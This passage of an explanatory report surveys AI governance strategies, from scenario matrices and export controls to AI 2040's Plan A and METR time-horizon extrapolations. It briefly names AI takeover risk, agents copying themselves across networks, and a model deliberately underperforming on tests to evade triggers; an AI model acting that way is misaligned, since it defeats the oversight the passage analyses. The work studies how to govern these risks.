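| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Mobilise government and industry to get there first, and explore mutual restraint with China |
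| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Protect the lead and set a pace that safety work can match |
| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Build defences against AI that many others will soon have |
| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Hold back, or use a brief lead to strengthen defences |
| Five | Bounded | Hard | Racing | Support industry for the long term and get AI into wide use early |
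| Six | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | Turn a comfortable lead into shared prosperity |
| Seven | Bounded | Easy | Racing | Spread American systems abroad faster than China spreads its own |
| Eight | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | Make American and allied systems the world's default |

Before they describe the worlds, Sullivan and Feldman define success. AI should strengthen national security, broad prosperity and democratic values, at home and among allies, and extend American advantages over China. They then recommend a procedure:

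1. Choose a base case, the world that seems most likely, and check whether each proposed policy makes sense in it.
2. Look for ways to prevent or soften the worst outcomes in the most dangerous worlds, even if those worlds seem unlikely.
3. Find out which policies work in several worlds, which ones the government could reverse, and which would do damage if the base case were wrong.
4. Keep a plan ready for each of the eight worlds.
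5. Track signals, such as the pace of progress, the speed at which others replicate new capabilities and shifts in Chinese investment, and update the odds of each world.

The intelligence agencies would track the signals. The National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president, would test policies against the worlds.

Like mission command, this approach fixes the purpose and lets the means change, but it also relies on probabilities, which many methods for deep uncertainty postpone or avoid. Because success is defined at the start, the analysis leaves out disagreement about values. An official who cared more about cooperating with China than about staying ahead of it would want different priorities in most of the eight worlds.

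American experience supports the second step. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* points out that policymakers could foresee many of the forces behind the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. But they mostly had not planned for the most difficult forms those forces might take, so they had to rework their strategies in a hurry.

### Export controls in four of the worlds

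The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips. Sullivan and Feldman discuss these export controls in the four worlds where China is racing:

- In World One, the United States would tighten controls as far as it could enforce them, cover every layer of the chip supply chain and get its allies to do the same.
- In World Three, the value of controls depends on why catching up is easy. If China has good chips of its own, they are almost useless. If China relies on theft or distillation, they can still buy some time.
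- In World Five, controls slow China down, but they must not stop American companies from deploying their systems abroad.
- In World Seven, controls bring less benefit, and in extreme cases they could hurt the American effort to spread its systems.

Moderate controls therefore look fairly robust, because they help somewhat in most of these worlds and do clear harm only in an extreme version of one. The strictest controls suit only World One.

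Controls also affect which future occurs, unlike a coastal town's dike, which has no effect on how fast the sea rises. Sullivan and Feldman note that tighter controls can make catching up harder. This complicates their test of whether a policy is reversible. A government can lift a control in a day, but if the control has already pushed China into developing its own chips, lifting it will not restore China's dependence on American ones.

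### How likely the base case can be

With eight worlds, even the most likely one may have a low probability. Suppose an official puts the chance of superintelligence at 40%, the chance that catching up is hard at 50% and the chance that China is racing at 60%, and treats the three as independent. The most likely worlds are Five and Seven, at 18% each (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6). Because these two call for different export controls, picking the most likely world as a base case does not determine the policy.

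Dewar and colleagues thought that planning for the most likely future worked well only when that future had at least an even chance. For one world to have an even chance, the official would have to be about 79% sure of each of the three answers, since 0.79 × 0.79 × 0.79 is roughly 0.5.

The three answers also affect one another. Sullivan and Feldman expect that if the United States reached superintelligence while China was not racing, China would start to race almost at once. The official's figures give World One a 12% chance (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6). If China always races once superintelligence is in sight, World Two becomes impossible and World One's chance rises to 20%, so an official who ignores this link will underestimate World One, the world that most needs a hedge.

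The scheme has several parts of an adaptive plan: contrasting futures, hedges, signposts and named organisations to watch them. Its trigger for changing course is vague. Senior officials should be ready to recommend changes when a different world begins to look most likely, but Worlds Five and Seven are tied, so a minor piece of news could put one ahead. The scheme also makes no allowance for lead time. The mobilisation in World One might require new legal powers, which Congress would have to debate and pass first.

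Sullivan and Feldman do not simulate the worlds or calculate regret, so an official cannot see how much a policy would lose in a world it doesn't suit. Sytsma calculated regret for packages of automation policy using a model of growth and inequality, but nobody has a comparable model of how China would respond to an American superintelligence.

The matrix also has no separate question about whether people could control a superintelligence. Sullivan and Feldman discuss loss of control within several worlds, but suggest adding an axis for beneficial versus dangerous superintelligence only once superintelligence appears within reach.

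### Building the ability to regulate later

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, two lawyers, want governments to prepare without choosing a most likely future. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, recommend that democratic governments avoid heavy regulation for now and quickly build the ability to regulate well later. The Institute for Law & AI (2026), where both work, lists the four assumptions behind the proposal:

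1. Within ten years, AI could transform society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
2. It is profoundly uncertain what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, and how society should manage them.
3. A technology this powerful, with both civilian and military uses, will eventually need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they cannot wait until the technology exists.

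The fourth assumption is an argument about lead time, like the Environment Agency's reason for making its decision on the Thames Barrier earlier.

Many of the measures would give governments better information. AI companies would publish some facts about their safety practices and report more sensitive ones privately, and independent auditors would later check both. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring developers of the most advanced systems to report their safety tests and how they protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send an email every few months. The government dropped the rule after President Trump revoked the order it was based on.

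Whistleblower laws would also protect employees who report a serious danger even when nobody has broken a law. California's SB 53 already protects employees who disclose catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to assess or manage those risks.

Other measures would give governments more expertise. Winter and Bullock consider hiring the most important measure, and suggest a reserve of private-sector experts whom the government could call on in an emergency. Britain gives its AI Security Institute about ten times as much money as the United States gives its counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Governments would also help companies protect their model weights, because a government loses the option of controlling a model once a foreign power has stolen it.

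Winter and Bullock also want rules that officials can update easily. SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model, having apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. California would have needed a new law to change the threshold, whereas a regulator could have changed it much faster.

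For the same reason, they oppose cancelling state AI laws before federal rules exist to replace them. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so correcting a mistake might take years. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill.

The proposal is "radical" because Winter and Bullock would have governments spend almost without limit on such measures. They argue that even a 5% chance of success would justify a programme's cost. A $1 billion programme with that chance breaks even on average if success is worth $20 billion, which is far less than the value of an industrial revolution. This expected-value argument doesn't depend on the 5% being exactly right. But it would justify almost any programme with a small chance of helping, so it doesn't help a government choose which ones to staff first when experts are scarce.

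### Too weak, too strong, or too late

People who favour strict licensing or a ban think these measures are too weak. Winter and Bullock reply that a treaty to prohibit advanced AI has no realistic chance of becoming law soon, and that its supporters can back the smaller measures while they campaign for it. This is a good answer to people who want more than the proposal offers, but it is less convincing to those who think waiting will itself remove options. If a company publishes a dangerous model's weights, no later law can recall them. Winter and Bullock's own reason for guarding weights against theft would also support restricting their publication now.

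Libertarians have the opposite worry, that officials given new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock answer that elected politicians should oversee the agencies, and that most of the measures they propose add knowledge and staff rather than coercive power. They deliberately leave out wider emergency powers. They cite the American government's dispute with Anthropic, in which officials appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish the company over a contract negotiation. They also suggest that governments use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

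Their safeguards depend on the agencies remaining competent and trusted. A reader of Bullock (2026), a shorter version of the argument, doubted that this was possible after the Supreme Court ruled in June that the Federal Trade Commission was no longer independent of the president. The reader argued that an agency will find it hard to build an expert staff if the president can fire its members at will.

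The most serious gap is how to reach a decision to act. Bullock concedes that he cannot promise everyone will agree on when AI has become advanced enough to regulate. He and Winter suggest if-then rules but do not propose a trigger for any of them. The town with the salt marsh gained from waiting because it would act on what it learned about the boats, but a legislature gains much less from waiting if it receives alarming test results and cannot agree on a response.

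The proposal covers the preparation part of an adaptive plan, including several agencies to collect information. It does not compare measures across a set of futures, use simulation or regret, or require anyone to act at a particular point.

### Similar measures from an opposite forecast

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through the economy gradually and against many obstacles, as electricity did in factories. They worry less about a system escaping control than about people using AI to increase inequality, weaken democracy or carry out attacks.

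They reject basing policy on the probability of an AI catastrophe, because forecasters have neither similar cases to count nor a precise model, and their personal estimates often differ by factors of ten or more. They argue that policymakers should instead choose policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong, and should avoid restricting people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that others can reasonably reject.

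Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on resilience, which they define as taking action before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage. They sort the measures into four groups:

- protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as a free press and fair labour markets;
- building knowledge and skill, through research on risks, transparency rules and technical experts in government;
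- preparing for known dangers, through early warning systems, reports of harmful incidents and whistleblower protections;
- spreading control of AI, through competition, open models and several regulators instead of one.

They call the first three groups "no regret" policies. In the strict sense of regret used in robust decision making, such policies have low regret rather than none, since an early warning system costs money even if it never issues a warning. Winter and Bullock accept that their own measures would be mostly redundant if AI progress stalled.

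Narayanan and Kapoor's second and third groups closely match Winter and Bullock's list, although the two pairs disagree about how much AI is likely to change the world. That is some evidence that transparency, incident reports and whistleblower protections are robust choices. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, also accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right, but on the grounds that AI is so unusual. However, this agreement does not show that the measures will work, because all these writers could be overestimating what a regulator can do with the information.

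For the fourth group of measures, however, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course. They acknowledge that open models would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligence harder to control. A government following this advice would need a signpost that gave it warning well before a dangerous model was published, because after publication it could only stop the release of later models.

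They also oppose export controls, as part of a wider case against limiting who can obtain powerful AI. They argue that enforcement would have to become steadily harsher, because the knowledge needed to build powerful AI is already widespread and the cost keeps falling. Restrictions would also leave more people dependent on a few models with the same weaknesses. Computer worms exploited a similar uniformity in the 2000s, when they spread through the many machines that ran Microsoft Windows. A country that relied on restrictions would also be badly exposed if the weights of a powerful model leaked.

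Sullivan and Feldman would apply the strictest controls in World One, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider unlikely. So whether those controls belong in a robust plan depends on whether the planner includes World One, just as the town's choice of dike depended on whether it included a very fast rise in sea level. Both sides accept that some policies help in one future and do harm in another. More analysis can identify those policies, but a government still has to decide how much harm in other futures it will accept in return for protection against World One.

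### Six objectives and a strategy for riding out the transition

Researchers at RAND have compared national strategies by what they are trying to achieve. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, argue that American plans concentrate on the technology and pay too little attention to the wider change in society. They set out six archetypal strategies and finish with several no-regret steps that could serve as a foundation. Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, a blog that publishes summaries by ChatGPT, gives the six objectives as:

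- keeping American leadership in AI technology, responsibly;
- getting AI into use across the American economy;
- making the United States the centre of the world's AI networks;
- ensuring that AI is safe at home;
- sharing the benefits among Americans;
- sharing the benefits with the rest of the world.

These objectives often support one another, but they can compete for the same money and political effort. A government might spend its next billion dollars on chips if it mainly wants to lead in technology, or on retraining workers if it mainly wants to share the benefits. Comparing the archetypes makes this choice visible, whereas the eight worlds vary the circumstances and keep the objective fixed.

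In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) aim more narrowly to avoid a strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes. They draw on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. A country whose missiles can survive a first strike has less reason to fire early in a crisis. Similarly, if the United States could withstand an attack on its AI industry and counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons, the rival would have less to gain from attacking.

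Frelinger and Mueller set a broad goal that, like those of other AI strategists, leaves the later state of the world open. They do not try to win the AI race or slow it down. Their goal also hedges against the United States not being first.

RAND has also run crisis exercises. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) explain in *Infinite Potential* that each scenario is both an emergency and a signpost on the way to a transformed world.

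### Resilience as an advantage

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026), also at RAND, gives competitive governments a selfish reason to prepare for accidents. He expects damaging AI incidents to become common, drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that small failures in complex, tightly linked systems combine in ways that nobody foresees and safety devices cannot entirely prevent. In that case, a country would do best by maximizing its benefits from AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption, even if another country developed advanced AI first.

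Jackson describes four futures in which AI brings large benefits, but the damage ranges from occasional local incidents to a "firestorm" that far outweighs those benefits. He then compares the winner of the race with a runner-up that gets the technology later but suffers 5% less damage.

An example shows when this small difference matters. Suppose AI brings each country benefits worth 100 a year, and the winner starts five years before the runner-up.

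| Winner's yearly damage | Winner's yearly result | Runner-up's yearly result | When the runner-up's total is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | +50 | +52.5 | After 105 years |
| 95 | +5 | +9.75 | After about 10 years |
| 102 | −2 | +3.1 | From the start |
| 110 | −10 | −4.5 | From the start, but both countries lose |

A 5% saving is decisive when damage nearly cancels the benefits. When damage is much lower, the head start matters more, and when it is much higher, a country needs a saving far larger than 5%. Jackson's comparison also assumes that benefits and damage stay constant, and that the runner-up suffers no damage before it adopts the technology. The last assumption is doubtful in his two worst futures, where damage spreads across borders.

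This is a worked example rather than a simulation across thousands of futures, but it shows a condition under which resilience would change the result. A government that collected reliable reports of AI incidents could use the ratio of damage to benefits as a signpost.

Jackson finds that official strategies rarely present skill in handling AI accidents as a way to get ahead of other countries. Those of the United States, China and the European Union do not. The American AI Action Plan of 2025 seeks an advantage mainly through rapid development and deployment. China's latest five-year plan calls for managing AI risks throughout a system's life, and its "AI+" policy adds monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The European Union puts much more emphasis on safety.

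According to Winter and Bullock, officials can adapt the EU's AI Act by amending its technical annexes and procedures, but its central definitions are fixed. For example, some of its rules apply to AI models rather than to the companies that make them, so it is often unclear whether a company that modifies an existing model has created a new one with its own obligations.

Jackson's argument may matter most to countries that are not trying to build the most advanced AI. They would have no development debts to repay and could learn from the leaders' mistakes before adopting the technology. But accidents elsewhere could disrupt their banks or power grids, so they could suffer some of the harm from AI before they receive many of its benefits. They therefore have reason to strengthen those systems before deciding how much AI to use.

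## Committing to one AI endgame or hedging across several (2025 and 2026)

Measures such as incident reports and stronger power grids can be adopted without deciding what lasting arrangement for AI they should lead to. Some groups have instead chosen an endgame and written a plan to reach it. The fullest such plan is *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a small American nonprofit. The same team earlier wrote *AI 2027*, a forecast in which a race to build superintelligence ends in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. *AI 2040* describes what the team wants to happen instead, which it calls Plan A. In the announcement, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call it "the least bad plan we currently know of".

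### Plan A, step by step

In Plan A's end state, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of about 2030. By then the public can inspect the values that developers give their AI systems, and dozens of companies in many countries have comparable systems. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, sets out the main steps:

1. In 2029 the United States and China agree to slow down. Owners of data centres and chip factories declare their large purchases and sales, and foreign inspectors check them. Developers stop training new models but keep running existing ones.
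2. In 2030 training resumes under four principles. Developers slow down whenever safety requires it, publish almost all their research, let other companies and countries catch up, and keep progress reversible.
3. Until 2035 developers improve AI mainly by using more computing power, because a government can switch off a data centre but cannot recall a published algorithm.
4. In 2035 AI matches the best human experts in every field, and developers pause again. They use these systems to work out how to make stronger ones safe.
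5. In 2040 regulators loosen the limits. People hand over so much to AI that they could no longer shut it all down, and development continues towards superintelligence.

The dates are less firm than the title suggests. The second pause can continue indefinitely if nobody has solved alignment, according to the summary of *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, 80,000 Hours' interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the project. The plan is a kind of backcast, but the team wrote it forwards as a story. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that many ambitious plans for AI prove unworkable once someone works out in detail how people would carry them out.

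### What the plan assumes, and what happens if the deal fails

*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a scenario in which the American government acts in the best interests of its own country and the world, while China behaves as the team thinks it really would. The team also expects the United States to keep its lead in AI, which would give China a reason to want a deal.

In a supplement on the plan's assumptions, Thomas Larsen, who led the work, says that building many more data centres during the slowdown makes sense only if three conditions all hold. Faster scaling must bring large benefits, for example because secret projects might otherwise catch up. Inspectors must be able to verify what the data centres are doing, and countries must be able to destroy them if the deal fails.

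In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman reports that the team estimates a roughly 48% chance of the deal collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. To prepare for this, the team proposes what it calls "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each country would build its new data centres within its rival's reach, China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, the United States and Canada would move to seize the Chinese data centres, but China would destroy them first. The American ones would also be destroyed, leaving both countries with roughly the computing power they had before the deal.

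Tom Davidson doubts that this hedge would work. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, he uses the team's own figures to show how much depends on it. Computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, and each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times faster:

speed-up = 5ⁿ, where n is the number of tenfold increases

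An explosion that would have lasted a year in 2030 would be 5² = 25 times faster in 2033, lasting about two weeks, and 5⁴ = 625 times faster in 2040, lasting about 14 hours. If the deal fails and the data centres survive, the world is in more danger than if nobody had tried Plan A.

Davidson worries most about whether a government would carry out the destruction. Nuclear deterrence keeps the peace when both sides are reluctant to strike, but here that reluctance would let a country cheat without being punished. A government that destroyed its rival's data centres would lose its own, and both countries would also have to destroy their chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of their economies.

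He would rather begin by limiting computing power and letting algorithms improve slowly. His reason is option value, since people can build data centres later but will strongly resist destroying existing ones. He isn't sure which route is safer, and his argument doesn't depend on knowing. But his route also includes irreversible steps, because better algorithms can leak to secret projects and nobody can take them back.

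### How the team compares its plan with the alternatives

Eli Lifland, another member of the team, estimated how well each plan would work if the United States attempted it starting in early 2029. The last column of the table gives the range of five team members' estimates of how likely each plan is to happen.

| Plan | What the United States does | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance it happens |
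|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agrees a verified slowdown with other countries | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B | Sabotages Chinese AI and uses the extra time for safety | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Slows its own companies through regulation | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C | Lets the leading company spend some of its lead on safety | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D | Races at nearly full speed | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Lifland has little confidence in the exact figures but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than B, C or D. A fifth option, Plan S, would halt frontier development. The team thinks it might be better than Plan A, but it is not in Lifland's table.

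Plan A can be a good goal despite its low chance of happening, because what matters to an advocate is how much good it does to make a plan slightly more likely. On Lifland's figures, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A adds 0.01 × (42 − 10) = 0.32 percentage points to the chance of a great future. Moving it from D to C+ adds 0.15. Campaigning for Plan A is therefore better unless the same effort would raise the probability of C+ by more than about twice as much.

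In August 2026, four weeks after publishing the plan, the team suggested starting instead with American regulation and expanding it into an international agreement. One option would let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. According to 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo reasons that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing American progress would also slow China's. The new order is also a better hedge, because the United States would still have its own rules if talks with China failed.

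### Does Plan A leave room to learn?

Séb Krier, who works at an AI company and writes about policy, objects to any big plan made in advance. He argues that governments' real strategies usually keep options open, while Plan A fixes too much and leaves too little room for trial and error. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* argues that the plan allows more trial and error, because it gives ten more years for experiments and lets outsiders see the results.

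Each side is right about a different part of the plan. Plan A leaves alignment methods to competing companies, much as an umbrella strategy would. But governments would have to make enormous changes, some of them hard to undo, before the extra learning could begin. A reader of *AI 2040* on the Alignment Forum argued that uncertainty favours plans people can amend later, which counts against publishing almost all research. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on the same forum network, warns that the inspection equipment would give governments physical access to nearly everything people do with AI. A government could later drop the plan's privacy rules and keep the equipment.

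The same critique also faults the deal for having no procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after its release. American regulators want a ban and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents threaten each other until they agree. Nuclear deterrence relies on radar that can detect a missile launch, whereas here the warning might come from experts who disagree. Plan A therefore has a drastic action prepared but no agreed trigger for it. The team replied that it had debated how much structure to impose, that even a loose deal would be better than the present situation, and that it would welcome a better procedure.

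Friedman objects that a scenario meant to test a policy cannot simply assume the political change that the policy depends on. This is a fair criticism of Plan A as a test, but an advocate can still use Plan A to show what politicians would have to agree to.

### Betting on a halt or on deterrence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group, argued in 2025 for an international halt to work on superintelligence. MIRI bets that nobody can make superintelligence safe with anything like current methods, and that governments can enforce a halt until someone finds a safer way. Its president, Nate Soares, quoted in the blogger Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, expects people who use AI to help them work on alignment to settle on wrong answers and push ahead anyway. He still gives Plan A some chance, because it might produce evidence that persuades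 world leaders to switch to a halt.

The AI Futures team expects even a well-run halt to collapse within about a decade, and the race to then resume with less safety research done. It still recommends a halt to anyone who thinks that a deal would be stable and that building more capable AI early in the deal would add little to safety. Both plans start by stopping the training of new frontier models, so governments could take that step before choosing between them.

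Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang rely on deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that once states understand what AI means for national security, each will sabotage any rival project that threatens it, and that this prospect can discourage all of them from racing for dominance. They would also use AI to strengthen their own country's economy and armed forces, and keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Rivals need not agree on what future they want, which is an advantage when no common authority can settle the matter. But the strategy assumes that states can detect a threatening project in time and disable it without starting a war. It would fail if a project were well hidden or a government were too afraid of escalation to attack.

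### Nine visions and what they have in common

Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues compare nine strategies of this kind in *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. The strategies differ in how much governments get involved, how centralised AI development is and how the great powers deal with one another.

Delaney and colleagues rate each vision for feasibility and for its effect on three dangers: a takeover by misaligned AI, a war caused by competition over AI, and a small group using AI to concentrate power. Green means a feasible vision or a low risk, red means an infeasible vision or a high risk, and yellow is in between. The ratings are the researchers' subjective judgements. Because they rate the dangers separately, a reader who mainly fears war and one who mainly fears a takeover can use the same table and choose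 different visions.

They then ask which policy objectives help under several visions. Better cybersecurity at AI companies is desirable under almost all nine. It would help even under Plan A, which calls for publishing algorithms but advises against publishing the weights of the most capable models. Increasing America's lead over China is more contentious, because it looks less valuable under visions meant to preserve an international balance of power.

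The AI Futures team's near-term recommendations include more transparency, more AI experts in government, tracking of AI chips and research into verification. These overlap with the measures proposed as "radical optionality", and a halt would also need chip tracking and verification research. Someone undecided between the plans could therefore support these measures now. But an objective that helps under every plan may not be enough to make any of them succeed. For example, good cybersecurity does not produce a treaty, and people who work only on shared objectives could miss the chance to negotiate one.

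### Dividing 100 units of effort

Suppose a strategist has 100 units of effort and is considering three endgames. She thinks exactly one of them fits the world, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Effort spent on the other two achieves nothing.

First, suppose the endgame that fits has a 0.5 chance of success if it gets at least 60 units, and no chance otherwise. If she puts everything into the first endgame, her overall chance of success is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If she divides her effort equally, each endgame gets about 33 units and her chance is zero.

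Now suppose there is no threshold, and the chance of success is 0.5 times the square root of the share of effort. Putting everything into the first endgame still gives 0.25. An equal split gives 0.5 × √(1/3), or about 0.29, whichever endgame fits.

| What the fitting endgame needs | Everything on the first | Equal split | Best division |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 60 units | 0.25 | 0 | At least 60 on the first: 0.25 |
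| At least 45 units | 0.25 | 0 | 50 each on the first two: 0.40 |
| At least 30 units | 0.25 | 0.50 | Equal split: 0.50 |
| No minimum (square root) | 0.25 | 0.29 | 65.8, 23.7 and 10.5: 0.31 |

The result therefore depends on how high the threshold is as well as whether there is one. With a threshold of 30 units, she can support all three endgames fully. The result also depends on how the chance of success rises with effort. If it rose in proportion to effort, the bet would again beat the equal split, by 0.25 to 0.17, even without a threshold. The equal split does better under the square-root rule because the first units of effort add more to the chance of success than later ones.

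In the 60-unit case, she could also spend 40 units finding out which endgame fits and the remaining 60 on that endgame. If the research always gives the right answer, her chance of success rises to 0.5. Researching first is better than betting immediately as long as the research is right more than half the time. But this works only if work on the endgame can wait until the research is done.

### Reasons to bet and reasons to hedge

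Some endgames probably do have thresholds. A treaty that binds only one of the two leading AI powers may achieve little, and inspectors who can see only half the world's chips cannot rule out a secret project using the other half. But Ryan Greenblatt, who helped write Plan A, thinks the plan would still be useful if governments carried it out only partly or badly. Zvi quotes him as saying that verification and very strong transparency would be enough to go "pretty far". If he is right, the bottom row of the table is a better guide to Plan A than the top one.

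A specific plan can also attract allies. People who might never unite around a list of sensible precautions can endorse a particular deal, and legislators can draft laws to bring it about. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed to Plan A, told readers to use it as a minimum standard and ask whether a politician's proposal would lead to an outcome as good.

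Time pressure strengthens the case for committing to one endgame, because building a coalition takes years. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. On that timetable, a strategist who spent three years comparing endgames would choose one too late to build a coalition for it.

The first reason to hedge is that the strategist's own model may be wrong. If the true probabilities are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, her bet on the first endgame is worth only 0.10, while the equal split under the square-root rule is still worth 0.29. The AI Futures team has reason to allow for such errors. Hamamoto reports that the team graded *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025 and found that progress had run at about 65% of the forecast pace.

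Betting on one plan can also have effects that outlast the plan. If governments back Plan A and the deal then breaks down, the published algorithms stay public and the data centres may remain. The bet can also ruin the other plans. A campaign of sabotage under Plan B would give China good reason to refuse the inspections that Plan A needs. A hedger would avoid such steps, but not every mixture of plans is a hedge. Sabotaging a rival a little while negotiating with it could wreck both plans.

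### Who is choosing

Whether to bet or hedge also depends on who is deciding, because a field can hedge even when each organisation in it bets on a single endgame. Suppose three organisations have 100 units each, an endgame needs 60, and effort above that threshold adds nothing. If all three back the most likely endgame, their joint chance of success is still 0.25. If each backs a different one, whichever endgame fits will get enough support, and the chance rises to 0.5.

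An organisation in this position should therefore consider what others are already doing. If another organisation already fully supports the first endgame, joining it adds nothing to the joint chance of success, while backing the second adds 0.15. This is true even though the second endgame has a lower chance of success on its own, 0.15 compared with 0.25. A foundation that funds several organisations can divide them between the endgames. Without someone to do this, organisations that read the same forecasts may all back the same one.

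This division of labour suits research better than government decisions. One group can design inspection equipment while another works out how to enforce a halt, but if both lobby the same officials for incompatible laws, they may cancel each other out. A president who has to decide in 2029 cannot both accept Chinese inspectors and order attacks on Chinese data centres. The president could still begin with the pause in training that Plan A and a halt share, and put off building more data centres until inspectors had shown they could detect cheating.

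## Whether adaptive plans can react in time to sudden or irreversible AI harm (2025 and 2026)

A government that puts off building data centres until inspectors can detect cheating is counting on having time to react, as every adaptive planner does. Adaptation can prevent a harm only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time from the first signal to permanent harm

The right-hand side of the condition is the time available to respond. A town can meet the condition by starting work on a new dike early, because the sea rises slowly and measurably. People planning for AI often don't know how much time they have to respond, and that time may shrink as systems improve.

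### Sudden, gradual and hidden harm

A sudden harm, such as AI agents copying themselves across the world's computer networks, may leave only days or hours to act. A government could spend all that time deciding what to do, so probably only responses prepared beforehand would be fast enough.

When harm is gradual, planners may have years to react, but there is no single moment when they must decide. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) give an example in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*. Developers train models on text from the internet, and a growing share of that text is written by other models, so errors and biases can build up from one generation of models to the next. Each batch of text does little harm, but AI-written text is still hard to detect, so developers may not be able to remove it later.

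A hidden harm can go undetected indefinitely, and nobody starts to decide or act until it is detected. A trigger based on test scores does not work if a model deliberately underperforms on the tests. Because planners cannot count on a signal, they have to search for hidden harm or prevent it.

### How far AI advances during a delay

METR measures a system's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the system completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. If the pace holds, the horizon grows during a delay by

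growth factor = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

The table applies this to several delays and three doubling times. A seven-month doubling time roughly matches the pace from 2019 through 2025, when horizons doubled a little less than twice a year (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The last column shows what would happen if the present pace doubled.

| Delay | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 1.8 months |
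|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| 15 days | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.21 |
| 2 months | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 24 months | 11 | 102 | about 10,000 |

If legislators start work today on a law that takes effect in 24 months, the best public systems will by then, at the present pace, have horizons about 100 times longer. That is some 2,700 hours, or more than a year of full-time work. During a two-month delay in reporting an incident, horizons would grow by a factor of only about 1.5.

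This extrapolation assumes that the doubling time stays constant for two years and that results on software tests carry over to the abilities that matter for harm. A system with a horizon 100 times longer is not 100 times more dangerous. The 100-fold increase is also a problem mainly for laws written around particular systems. A list of dangerous capabilities may become outdated as horizons grow, but a duty to report incidents stays useful.

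The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A 10% change either way would put the 24-month factor between about 67 and 170. The horizons are much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

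Cotra reports that METR put one model's horizon at about 12 hours in early 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the two ends of that interval are about 13 months of progress apart. METR has since added longer tasks, which should help, but a planner who sets a trigger at a particular horizon could still misjudge by many months when a system will reach it.

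Critics doubt that the trend describes real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's results with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. For the same models at 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant ratio would not change the growth factor. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied, and slower growth would give legislators more time.

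AI models are also weak at judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

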